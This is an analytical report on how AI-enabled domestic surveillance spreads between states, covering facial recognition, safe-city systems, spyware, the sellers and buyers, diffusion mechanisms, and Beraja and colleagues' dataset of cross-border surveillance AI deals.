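# How AI-enabled domestic surveillance spreads between states

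## The technology, the sellers and the buyers

Domestic surveillance is a government's monitoring of people inside its own territory, whether to catch criminals, police a border or keep track of opponents. For most of its history, the number of officers available to watch streets, listen to calls and read letters limited how many people a state could monitor. In AI-enabled surveillance, software does the recognising, matching, transcribing or flagging that those officers used to do. Governments buy much of this software, and the cameras and networks that feed it, from companies in other countries. Engineers, training and loans often come with the equipment, as do ideas about how police may reasonably use it.

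Automation matters especially to rulers who distrust their own security forces. Feldstein (2019) pointed out in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that it saves money and makes a regime less dependent on armed men who might one day seize power. Citizens who cannot tell whether a program is reading their messages may also censor themselves without being threatened.

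The tools fall into three broad groups: cameras with facial recognition, spyware for phones, and equipment that inspects internet traffic. AI is central to the cameras but marginal to the other two.

### Cameras that recognise faces

A facial recognition check begins when a camera captures an image and software locates a face in it. The software turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. It then compares the template with those on a watchlist, the file of people the operator wants to find, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold set by the operator, the software alerts an officer. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, a British guide for the public, simplifies when it describes the template as measurements such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline. Engineers train a neural network on very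 large sets of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The training, rather than any engineer, determines which features count. The neural network is the AI part of this process, while the comparison and the threshold are ordinary arithmetic.

A low match threshold catches more wanted people and stops more innocent ones. Some British forces use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. At that setting, London's Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 (about 0.5 per cent) were wrong, and made 962 arrests. The force scanned more than 3 million faces against a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security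 and liberty* (2026). In 2019 Feldstein cited an independent review that put the same force's error rate at 81 per cent. States that buy the technology today get a much more accurate product than early adopters did.

However, those results come from a short watchlist and good cameras. The software compares every face with every entry, so false alerts increase as the list grows, and poor images add more. Both problems affect retrospective searches, in which police compare a picture from a crime scene with a large archive. The British archive holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and POST describes 2025 tests of one algorithm used by police in which the false positive rate was highest for black women, at 9.9 per cent. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine wrongful arrests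 from mistaken matches by March 2026.

According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), British officers decide whether to act on an alert, and the system deletes the data of anyone who does not match the watchlist. Both safeguards are rules of British policing, and the technology works just as well without them, so a buyer elsewhere can fill the watchlist with protest organisers and keep every scan.

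A safe-city or smart-city system connects many such cameras to a police command centre, usually under a single contract. *Safety and regulating risks*, from Britain's Institute of Development Studies, describes packages with thousands of cameras that can recognise faces and licence plates. Huawei's account of its Nairobi project, quoted by Feldstein, lists 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a command centre serving more than 9,000 officers in 195 stations. The command centre lets police view the whole city and follow a car from district to district. AI recognises the faces and plates, and in some packages it also flags unusual movements or gathering crowds, as in the showcase system Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes in 2017. Much of the rest of the system is cable, screens, storage and cameras that only record.

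A signed contract is weak evidence that a surveillance system works. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that Phuket's celebrated smart city amounted to free Wi-Fi for tourists. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) reports Feldstein's later view that security agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are, and that rivalries between agencies keep them from pooling the data the systems depend on.

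### Spyware and internet inspection

Commercial spyware attacks one phone at a time. The operator, usually a police or intelligence agency, sends the phone an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw the manufacturer has not yet fixed. Some attacks require the target to tap a link, but in a "zero-click" attack the phone processes a malicious message without the owner doing anything. The exploit gives the operator control of the operating system and installs a hidden program that copies data to a server the operator can reach. *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026), published by the European digital-rights network EDRi, lists what such a program can access: messages, photos, contacts, location, browsing history, the microphone and the camera. Encrypted messaging is no defence, because the program reads the messages on the phone, where they are decrypted.

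Spyware does not require AI, and most of it is not AI. If an agency uses machine learning at all, it does so afterwards, to transcribe, translate or search what it has collected. This report covers spyware because many governments that buy AI surveillance also buy spyware, and because investigators have documented its spread unusually well.

Network inspection covers everybody's traffic at once. Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that gives its destination and a payload that carries the content. An ordinary router reads the header and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection equipment, which internet providers install where large volumes of traffic meet, reads further into the packet and checks what it finds against a set of rules. It can then log the connection, slow it, block it or copy it for an agency. Encryption now hides the content of most web pages, but the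 name of the site often remains visible, and the size and timing of the packets always do. AI has a modest role here. Plain blocking needs only a list of forbidden addresses, but a classifier trained on traffic patterns can often detect that someone is using a tool to get round a block, even when it cannot read the content. Feldstein (2022) reports in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system of this general kind from the Canadian firm Sandvine to monitor online traffic and communications.

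### The sellers

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, sells complete safe-city packages, and in 2019 Feldstein found its surveillance technology in at least fifty countries. Hikvision and Dahua, also Chinese, mainly make cameras. In his 2022 account, Feldstein put their combined share of the world surveillance camera market at nearly 40 per cent. ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei, supplied Marseille.

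The best-known non-Chinese sellers of face-matching software include NEC of Japan, Cognitec of Germany and IDEMIA of France, all of which supply British police. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's identification benchmark, which sellers often cite. Among American firms, Clearview AI matches faces against photographs scraped from social media, Palantir sells software that joins up separate databases, Cisco sells networking equipment, and IBM was an early promoter of smart cities. Britain's BAE Systems has sold internet interception technology.

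The spyware trade is centered elsewhere. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, the most notorious spyware. Intellexa, a group of companies that a former Israeli intelligence officer assembled and ran partly from Greece, sells Predator. Paragon, founded in Israel and American-owned since late 2024, sells Graphite.

Buyers can use several of these suppliers at once. According to Feldstein, Saudi Arabia bought safe city systems from Huawei, facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from BAE. Some buyers are local governments. A mayor initiated the Marseille project, so France may be described as having adopted a safe city when only one city government signed a contract.

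### Sorting the buyers by regime

To test whether democracies influence autocracies, researchers must first classify states. They mostly rely on published scores, chiefly those from Polity and V-Dem. Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace in the United States, rates each country from −10 to +10 on how its leaders gain office and what constrains them once there. By convention, countries scoring 6 or more are democracies, those scoring −6 or less are autocracies, and the rest are mixed. Its last release stops at 2018, before much of the adoption of AI surveillance. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), run from the University of Gothenburg, combines the judgements of thousands of country experts into indices from 0 to 1. It also sorts states into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. To count as either kind of democracy, a state needs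 an electoral score above 0.5 and multiparty elections that are free and fair in practice.

Whether India counts as a democracy depends on the index. Polity scored it 9 in 2018, well within its democratic range. V-Dem's 2021 report reclassified it as an electoral autocracy because its experts saw growing pressure on the press and civil society, which Polity's scheme barely registers. India is also a heavy user of the technology, and its police have used facial recognition to track down protesters. In July 2026 Kava and Karunakaran noted in *Explained*, an account of the Delhi police network for an Indian news site, that the country had no dedicated law on the subject. Delhi's cameras can therefore count for the claim that democracies adopt first if Polity's cut-off is used, with India perhaps setting an example to less free neighbours, or against it if V-Dem's is used, with India perhaps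 following an example.

Feldstein's 2022 essay places India among 67 "swing states", countries that mix democratic and autocratic traits. Of these, 44 (about two-thirds) had AI surveillance, compared with slightly under half of the other countries in his data. He chose the group partly on his own qualitative judgement, so the gap is suggestive at most.

### How many states have it

Feldstein's 2019 paper introduced the AI Global Surveillance Index, usually called the Carnegie index, which is still the starting point for most discussion of scale. With one full-time researcher and some volunteers, Feldstein searched news reports, company documents, academic work and other public sources on 176 countries. For each country, he looked for evidence that the government used safe-city platforms, facial recognition or "smart policing", meaning software that analyses crime data to direct officers or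 predict offences. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) repeated the search and added social media monitoring.

| Countries with documented use | 2019 index | 2022 update |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the tools counted | 75 of 176 | 97 of 179 |
| Safe-city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media monitoring | not in the totals | 38 |

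Democracies were well represented among adopters from the start. In 2019 the index recorded the tools in 51 per cent of liberal democracies, against 37 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of the two classes between, and Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of adoption. Military spending was a better one, as forty of the fifty biggest spenders had the technology. By 2022 democracies made up 52 of the 97 adopters, but the figures for the two years are not quite comparable because the method of classifying regimes changed. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the 2019 version averaged scores from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem on a ten-point scale, and classed countries scoring 8 or more as liberal democracies and those scoring 5 to 7.9 as electoral democracies. The 2022 essay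 used V-Dem's own classes, which counted India as an autocracy.

The index has larger problems than its labels. It records only whether a country has the technology, so a single city's pilot counts as much as China's national network. It also doesn't show when each country started, because Feldstein found it nearly impossible to date systems to a particular year, so it can't be used to show which countries followed others. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that the index included things it shouldn't have and missed others. Some of its sources described ordinary cameras from 2009 with no AI, and one covered a privately run shopping mall in Canada. The index also largely missed Hikvision's sales of AI cameras in almost every country. IPVM attributed Huawei's and IBM's high rankings to better publicity for their projects. Feldstein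 corrected several entries and replied that he was tracking government use at scale, not the sale of a few cameras. That is reasonable, but publicity affects the data on buyers as well as sellers. Democracies publish contracts and have journalists who read them, so some of their lead in the index may come from disclosure rather than greater use.

The Carnegie index was last updated in March 2022. The most useful recent count is narrower and measures spending. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies reported that eleven African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese smart-city surveillance, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria accounted for more than $470 million of that, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). In 2019 fewer than a quarter of sub-Saharan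 African countries were on the Carnegie index, the lowest share of any region. Spending figures are harder to inflate than press releases, but they don't show how many of the cameras use facial recognition. Among rich democracies, Britain has moved quickly. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, and the government plans to extend it to all of them.

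Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, which the London campaign group published on 12 October 2026, surveys facial recognition, spyware, social media monitoring, the interception of communications and mobile phone extraction, in which officers copy the contents of a phone in their possession. Its central finding is that democratic and authoritarian governments both use these tools in ways that erode human rights, and its cases support this. The facial recognition chapter covers Britain, Brazil and Israel with the occupied Palestinian territories, and the spyware chapter ranges from Poland and Greece to Egypt, Sudan and the Gulf monarchies. Because Privacy International looked for abuse, the report is good evidence that both kinds of government misuse these tools, but it does not show how often either does.

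## What it means for a practice to spread from one state to another

Diffusion means that one state's adoption of a practice changes the chance that another state adopts it. If Kenya's safe-city system helped to bring about a neighbour's, the neighbour would have been less likely to buy one had Kenya not done so. Diffusion can also make adoption less likely, as when a scandal over one country's cameras discourages another country from installing them. The Carnegie index listed more adopters in 2022 than in 2019, but this rise alone does not show diffusion, because governments may each have bought for their own reasons.

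Political scientists define the term in much the same way. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in the introduction to a symposium on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, wrote that diffusion occurs when a government's decisions depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices, sometimes through international organisations or private companies. Their null hypothesis, the assumption a researcher tries to disprove, is that every government decides independently. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, widens the definition to include bodies other than national governments and things other than policies. The wider definition suits surveillance because the buyer may be a mayor, as in Marseille.

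### Parallel adoption

States can adopt the same practice at the same time without influencing each other. When cameras and software become cheaper, ministries that have wanted them for years can afford them. A wave of bombings or kidnappings across a region gives several interior ministers the same reason to buy them. A company may offer easy credit to a dozen governments in one year. In each case, if one state had not bought the technology, the others still would have.

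States can also adopt the same practice independently because they have similar preferences. *The Globalization of Liberalization*, a study of how IMF member states opened their financial systems between 1967 and 1996, points out that liberal democracies might all favour open markets and open their own separately. Autocracies might likewise all want to watch their opponents, and buy the same surveillance products without following one another.

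A sales drive is the hardest of these causes to classify because one sales team can produce both parallel purchases and diffusion in the same month. If a company makes the same offer to ten ministries, their purchases are parallel. If it flies officials from nine of them to see the command centre that the tenth has already bought, the tenth ministry's purchase changes the others' chances of buying, and that is diffusion with the company as go-between.

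The shape of an adoption curve does not show whether states influenced one another. Simmons and colleagues found that privatisation, financial openness and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few early movers, then a rush, then a levelling off. Contagion could produce this curve, but Kandler and Steele show in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space* that it is equally consistent with buyers who decide independently and have different thresholds for buying. As the price of a camera network falls, a few rich police forces can afford one first, then the many in the middle, then the poorest, so total adoption also follows an S-shaped curve.

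### Why one government follows another

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

Learning means that officials see a policy tried elsewhere and revise their estimate of whether it works. In the strict version, which economists call Bayesian updating, they weigh all the available results. In practice they often notice only conspicuous successes, or the experience of countries they already talk to, and they can draw the wrong lesson. A study by Lee and Strang in the same symposium found that rich countries cutting public-sector jobs acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. If learning is at work, a policy's measurable success in one country should make adoption elsewhere more likely.

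When one country adopts a policy that makes it cheaper or safer for foreign investors, its rivals lose business unless they follow, whatever they think of the policy. Such policies should therefore spread among countries that sell similar goods or compete for the same investors.

Coercion occurs when a strong state, or a lender it influences, uses threats, aid or loan conditions to get a weaker state to do something it would otherwise not do. To show coercion, a researcher has to name the stronger party, establish that it wanted the policy and identify the means it used. Even then, the weaker government may have been willing. Simmons and colleagues cite the argument that some governments take IMF loans because they want the conditions imposed on them.

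Emulation means copying another government's policy because of who that government is. It may be a leading power or share the copying country's language, religion or history. The copying government may have no good evidence that the policy works. Researchers therefore infer emulation when a policy still follows cultural ties after they account for trade, power and measured success.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated four mechanisms of diffusion using smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguish learning, in which officials look at the policy itself, from emulation, which they call imitation, in which officials look at the government that adopted it. A child who avoids the stove after seeing someone burnt has learned, while a child who follows an older brother off the garage roof is imitating him.

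Earlier research had a weakness that Shipan and Volden set out to address. All four mechanisms typically make adoption more likely when neighbours adopt, so finding that neighbours matter does not explain why. They therefore measured each mechanism separately. They measured imitation by whether the nearest bigger city already had the restriction, and cities whose bigger neighbour had it were three times as likely to adopt it in a given year. When they accounted for the other mechanisms, the estimated effect fell to odds about 1.6 times as high, because much of the apparent imitation was learning. The effect of imitation also faded to roughly half its size when measured two years late, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

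Shipan and Volden had no direct measure of each law's success, so their learning result relies on the share of a state's population already living under such laws as an indication of how much cities could have learned. They defend this measure by arguing that the restrictions clearly worked and that cities rarely repealed them. The success of police cameras is much harder to establish, so the same measure could not distinguish learning from following a fashion.

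### Sale, copying and legitimization

Surveillance passes between states through three channels, and each can involve more than one of these mechanisms.

The sale of surveillance equipment is, on its own, little evidence of why the buyer adopted it. A lender that finances purchases only from its own country's suppliers may be mildly coercing the buyer. A demonstration at an existing customer's headquarters gives prospective buyers a chance to learn from that customer. Adoption by the seller's own government can also encourage adoption abroad, because large orders at home pay for development and lower the export price. Part of a fall in price may therefore count as diffusion, but any part caused by cheaper computer chips is an outside shock.

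Copying covers methods, training and laws, and it combines learning with emulation. For example, a police force may learn by studying another's arrest figures before changing its procedures, and a state may emulate a prestigious country by adopting a law because that country wrote it. Competition plays the smallest part in these channels, because a police camera network seldom affects trade or investment much, although a city may advertise one to investors and tourists.

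Legitimization makes a practice less politically risky to adopt. *The Globalization of Liberalization* describes a similar process for economic policy, in which each new adopter makes holding out more damaging to a government's reputation. It uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a tipping point. In its illustration, about 5 per cent of governments would adopt a policy even if no other did, about 15 per cent would refuse even if all the others adopted it, and the rest would wait until enough others had. The study's own results give the idea limited support. The worldwide share of countries with a given financial policy had few discernible effects, and the one statistically significant result was the opposite of what the idea predicts. By contrast, the policies of countries with the same dominant religion influenced every type of change the study examined. Policing differs from finance,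 but the finding is a reason to look for legitimization among particular peers before attributing it to a worldwide trend.

### Equipment, practice and norm

Equipment, practices and norms can all spread between states. Equipment is the cameras, software and servers. A practice is what officials routinely do with them, such as checking everyone at a demonstration against a watchlist. A norm is a shared view that the practice is acceptable.

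Equipment can arrive without the practice, as it did in Phuket's smart city. A practice can also spread without new equipment or a change in norms. For example, police officers on an exchange visit might learn to identify protesters from social media photographs, then do it at home with computers they already own. No contract would record the change, and their government might continue to condemn such methods in public.

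A state can adopt a norm without adopting the practice. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Strang and Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Poorer governments had accepted the principle but lacked the money to carry it out. The equivalent in surveillance would be a parliament that authorises live facial recognition before any of the country's police forces can run it.

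A researcher who counts only one kind of spread will miss the others. The Carnegie index, for example, would include Phuket's smart city but not the officers who returned from an exchange.

### A model of adoption

Researchers who want to measure influence usually estimate how likely each state is to adopt in each year, given that it has not done so already. A standard form is:

yearly chance of adopting = baseline × exp(effects of own traits + ρ × weighted adoption by other states)

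The baseline is the chance that a state adopts when it has typical traits and none of the states it is linked to have adopted. Exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, so exp(0) is 1 and leaves the baseline unchanged. Own traits include income, crime and military spending. Weighted adoption counts the other states that have adopted, each multiplied by the strength of its link to the state in question through trade, a border, a common language or a common supplier. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the strength of influence. If it is zero, other states' choices make no difference.

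Take a state with typical traits, a baseline of 5 per cent and ρ = 0.2. Two states linked to it have adopted, each with a weight of 1. Its chance this year is 0.05 × exp(0.2 × 2), which is 0.05 × 1.49, or about 7.5 per cent. That looks like a small increase, but it accumulates. Over ten years at 5 per cent a state has a 40 per cent chance of adopting, and at 7.5 per cent it has a 54 per cent chance. (The formula strictly gives a rate, which is close to a yearly chance only while it is small. With fifteen linked adopters it would exceed 100 per cent.)

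Real estimates can be much larger. *The Globalization of Liberalization* estimates that when the share of a country's competitors for capital that had liberalised rose by ten percentage points, the country became 1.8 to 2.1 times as likely to liberalise, equivalent to a ρ of 0.6 to 0.7 for every ten points. According to the study, such estimates can include the effects of unmeasured traits that the linked countries share.

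The simple count assumes that an adopter's influence lasts for ever and that every adopter influences every non-adopter equally. *Measuring Contagion in the Diffusion of Consumer Packaged Goods* (2024), which followed 5,912 households as 67 new products reached the shops, identifies both assumptions. Shipan and Volden's finding that imitation fades is evidence against the first. If one of the two adopters in the example acted years ago and has lost half its influence, the chance falls from 7.5 to about 6.7 per cent. The second assumption matters whenever some governments have more influence than others. To find out whether democracies in particular speed up adoption by autocracies, which is the aim of the forecast later in this report, a researcher has to count democratic adopters separately.

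The answer can also depend on which links between states a study considers. One study in the 2006 symposium found that developing countries signed investment treaties when their competitors had done so. *Spatial Effects in Dyadic Data* found that competitors' treaties mattered only if they were with the same capital-exporting country. Similarly, a government might react to any neighbour's purchase of surveillance cameras, or only to purchases from a supplier it is considering itself.

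### When a price fall looks like influence

Now let ρ be zero, so that governments don't influence each other. Suppose the chance of buying is inversely proportional to price, and cheaper chips cut the price by 18 per cent a year. Suppose also that one state linked to the state in the example happens to adopt in each of the next two years.

| Year | Linked adopters | Price (start = 100) | Chance with influence only (ρ = 0.2) | Chance with price only (ρ = 0) |
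|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 82 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 67 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The two explanations predict the same purchases. A researcher who left price out of the formula would calculate ρ = 0.2 even if no state had influenced another.

Comparing states within a single year removes part of the problem. In year 2, a state with no linked adopters has a 5 per cent chance of adopting if influence is the cause and a 7.5 per cent chance if price is. Shipan and Volden made this kind of comparison by giving each year its own term in the calculation, but that only deals with causes that affect all states equally. A regional discount or a regional run of terrorist attacks raises the chances of adoption in the same states that have the closest links to one another.

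In *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity*, Egami (2018) calls this contextual confounding and distinguishes it from homophily bias, in which similar parties form links because they are similar. Two autocracies may cooperate on policing because both already wanted to monitor dissidents. Egami cites research in which such errors inflated estimates of influence by 300 to 700 per cent. If the ρ of 0.2 in the example were inflated by that much, its true value would be between 0.025 and 0.05, and two linked adopters would raise a 5 per cent chance of adoption only to about 5.3 to 5.5 per cent.

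### Evidence that can tell them apart

The first thing to check is timing, because a state that copies another must decide after it, and late enough to have known about its decision. Egami built a more demanding test on the same principle. It checks whether neighbours' behaviour is associated with something that happened too early for that behaviour to have caused it. If it is, the two must share a cause.

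Egami applied the test to monthly records of physical attacks on refugees in German counties in 2015 and 2016, which earlier research had described as spreading from place to place. Egami compared the risk of an attack in a county where 27 per cent of the neighbourhood had seen attacks with the risk in a county where none had. Models with few controls put the effect at about 5 percentage points, but they failed the test. The model that passed, which allowed flexibly for changes over time, put the effect below 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In eastern counties with many school dropouts, however, the effect was still about 6 points. A small average effect can therefore hide strong influence in a few susceptible places, and the same could be true of states with weak courts and legislatures.

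The method is hard to use on surveillance. It requires frequent observations of a repeatable event, but each state first adopts surveillance technology only once, and the Carnegie index doesn't record adoption dates. Monthly records of new contracts would suit the method better. Until somebody assembles them, researchers have to rely heavily on documents.

Contracts show who sold what, when, and who provided the credit. They are good evidence of a sale, and sometimes of influence, if the specification asks for a system like another city's. Their dates can mislead, because officials may have decided to buy a year or more before signing. Training records, such as course lists and visit reports, show that one government's methods reached another's officers. They are stronger evidence of copying when the officers later changed how they worked.

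Copied legal text is stronger evidence that a practice has spread than the adoption of similar policies. Two legislatures facing the same crime wave may both authorise facial recognition independently, but they are unlikely to arrive at the same unusual definitions in the same order. Both could still have copied from a common source, such as a model law, rather than one from the other.

Officials' stated reasons are easy to find but can be misread. A minister who cites London's cameras may have been persuaded by them, or may have decided long before and then looked for a respectable example. Minutes and internal memos from before the decision can help show which. An example chosen after the decision is still evidence of legitimization, since the minister evidently expected it to disarm critics, but it is not evidence that London's choice caused the purchase.

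Refused sales come closest to an experiment, because the supply changes while the buyer's wishes stay the same. If the buyer gives up after a company or its government refuses the sale, that seller was essential. If the buyer obtains an equivalent product elsewhere (substitution), its demand did not depend on that seller. Substitution does not rule out copying or legitimization, however, because the buyer may have come to want the product by watching other governments.

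## Who sells facial recognition to whom

Contracts are the clearest evidence that surveillance technology has passed from one country to another. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, records 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which sellers from 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. Each deal has a year, unlike the entries in the Carnegie index. The paper is best known for finding that China sells this technology more widely than any other country, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. It also found that mature democracies made about twice as many purchases per country, on average, as the rest.

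The figures here come from the 2025 version of the paper, which the economists have revised several times since 2023. In May 2026 Kao still listed it as a working paper with an invitation to resubmit to the *American Economic Review*, so the numbers may change again.

### From press releases to a dataset

The team started with the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 paper, which lists about 1,300 news reports, company documents and other sources. A program downloaded each one, and language software picked out the seller's country, the buyer's country, the company, the year and whether the deal was for a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked whether each source described a real sale of AI from one country to another, and only 313 did.

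Next they searched the website of every company in Feldstein's paper, along with press coverage of those companies. The search produced 15,351 documents and raised the total to 1,377 deals. Feldstein had been looking for surveillance states, so his list of companies might have been biased. To correct for that, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a commercial database of firms, which raised the total to 1,636 deals.

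To test the software, the team read all 206 documents about Google that it had rejected and found two it should have kept. That is a good result for sorting documents, but it doesn't show how many deals were never announced.

The collection covers more than facial recognition, although the paper often uses that name for it. Its examples include Huawei's safe-city system in Laos, a Bosch security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli "digital intelligence" product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. It also includes sales to private companies, because the economists reason that many of them are government subcontractors. As a check, the economists repeated their main calculations using only smart-city deals, in which they treat the government as the buyer.

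Most of the analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, because deals elsewhere were scarce. This sample contains 1,488 deals. China made 238 of them, with 83 countries, and the United States made 211, with 57. Together they made only 30 per cent of the deals. Germany is also a major seller. In the full dataset it had 124 smart-city deals, second to China's 158.

### Who buys most

| Average deals per country, 2008–2021 | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
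|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Smart-city deals, all sellers | 14.7 | 6.4 |

The row for other countries is the total minus the Chinese and American deals. It accounts for most purchases in both groups, so a debate about only Chinese and American sales leaves out most of the trade. The gap between the groups is just as wide for smart-city deals, so private buyers in rich countries do not explain the gap.

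Wealth explains much of the gap in purchases between mature democracies and other countries. The typical mature democracy in the sample made 2.1 times as many purchases as the typical autocracy or weak democracy, but its economy is about three times as large. Relative to the size of their economies, autocracies and weak democracies bought somewhat more. A few heavy buyers also pull up the average for mature democracies, where the standard deviation in the number of deals is 32.3, nearly twice the average. Fuller disclosure by democracies may also inflate their figure, as it may in the Carnegie index.

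Even so, mature democracies did not start buying later than autocracies. That removes one possible objection to the claim that adoption by democracies speeds adoption by autocracies, but it falls far short of proving the claim. The economists did not estimate whether one country's purchase made another's more likely (ρ in the model of adoption), though someone could try to do so using their dated deals.

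### China's advantage as a seller

China sells a great deal of everything, so a long list of Chinese surveillance deals might only reflect its size as an exporter. To isolate surveillance AI, Beraja and colleagues compared it with other advanced goods, using 16 categories in United Nations trade statistics that cover products such as robots, drones and genomic equipment. For every pair of countries and every product, they recorded a 1 if the first country sold any to the second and a 0 if it sold none. They then estimated:

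chance of a trade link = a + b₁ × (seller is China) + b₂ × (product is surveillance AI) + b₃ × (both) + effects of GDP and distance

The last of these coefficients, b₃, is the interaction coefficient, which measures how much better China does in surveillance AI than expected from its exports of other advanced goods and other countries' exports of surveillance AI. China is an ordinary exporter of other advanced goods once its size is taken into account (b₁ = −0.026). Other countries are 36 percentage points less likely to have a link with a given buyer in surveillance AI than in another advanced product (b₂ = −0.356). China's advantage over them is 47 points greater in surveillance AI than in the other products (b₃ = 0.474).

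That figure measures how widely China sells, not its market share. China accounts for 16 per cent of the deals in the sample. The calculation also counts each customer country only once, which favours China because it averages 2.9 deals per customer country, against 3.7 for the United States.

The result holds under several changes. With smart-city deals alone, the coefficient is 0.383. When the team repeated the analysis with each of the other exporters in China's place, the United States came second, more than ten points behind China. This comparison is more convincing than the paper's small standard error for China (0.030), because a standard error, which measures how far a result might be off by chance, is hard to estimate from a group with one member.

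### The tilt towards autocracies

In the 2025 version, the economists make two claims about countries that are not mature democracies. Such countries are more likely than others to buy surveillance AI from abroad, and they are also more likely to choose a Chinese seller. The abstract of the version that Beraja and colleagues released in September 2023 included only the claim about China.

In the first claim, "more likely" means relative to a country's usual imports of advanced technology, which matters when comparing the claim with the averages in the table. After allowing for GDP and distance, countries that are not mature democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced goods from a given seller. For surveillance AI, the interaction coefficient of 0.033 nearly cancels that gap, so they were about as likely as comparable mature democracies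 to have a surveillance AI link with a given seller.

The second and stronger claim is about China's customers. The economists tested whether China's surveillance AI went to different kinds of government than its other advanced goods did. A weak democracy or autocracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy of the same economic size and distance from China to have bought Chinese surveillance AI at least once (interaction coefficient 0.222, standard error 0.103). For China's other advanced goods, the difference was close to zero. The plausible range for the surveillance AI estimate is about 2 to 42 points, so the tilt toward weak democracies and autocracies is reasonably well supported, but its size is very uncertain.

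For American exports the same coefficient was −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077, which amounts to no tilt either way. American companies made three times as many deals per mature democracy as per other country, but the coefficient allows for GDP and is not affected by repeat sales to the same country. Among deals made before 2018, American sellers favoured mature democracies, with a coefficient of −0.230, while China's tilt was smaller and less certain, at 0.166 with a standard error of 0.099. The economists looked at these earlier deals to check whether limits that three American companies later placed on their own sales had produced the Chinese tilt, and concluded that they had not.

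A more important gap in the calculation is that it controls for a country's total GDP but not its income per head, and autocracies tend to be poorer than democracies. In a separate exercise, the economists replaced regime type with 167 other characteristics, one at a time. Countries with above-median income per head were 24 points less likely to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other goods, an effect as large as that of regime type. Having a large labour force mattered as much. Testing each characteristic separately cannot distinguish autocrats' preference for Chinese surveillance from a preference for Chinese products among poorer and more populous countries.

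The Washington think tank CSIS (2019) found a similar pattern, with the same ambiguity. It identified 73 safe-city agreements that Huawei had made in 52 countries, and the partners tended to be illiberal, middle-income and in Asia or Africa.

### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy Chinese surveillance AI to control their opponents, they should buy more of it during political unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested this with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports worldwide. They counted 18.4 million events that indicated unrest, and asked whether a country was more likely to make a deal with China in a year when it had more unrest than usual. They compared each country with itself over time, so that differences in regime type, wealth and size between countries would mostly not distort the result. They also controlled for anything that affected every country in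 a given year.

Among autocracies and weak democracies, a rise in unrest of one standard deviation came with a 7.3-point increase in the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. This estimate is 1.8 times its standard error of 4.1 points, a little short of the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Controlling for each country's own trend, trade and GDP raised the estimate to 9.7 points, with a standard error of 4.8, which just passes. For smart-city deals, the estimates were 4.0 points (standard error 2.3) without these controls and 5.6 points (2.7) with them.

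Deals did not rise before unrest, which gives some support to the idea that unrest came first. They would have risen if governments had been buying in anticipation of it. In the simplest version, deals fell by 2.4 points in the year after unrest, with an error of 1.3. That fall is about as well established as the rise, and may mean that some governments brought forward purchases they would have made anyway.

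There was no such result for mature democracies, where the estimate was −5.5 points with a standard error of 4.9. If the two groups' estimates are independent, the difference between them is about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that different kinds of government respond differently to unrest.

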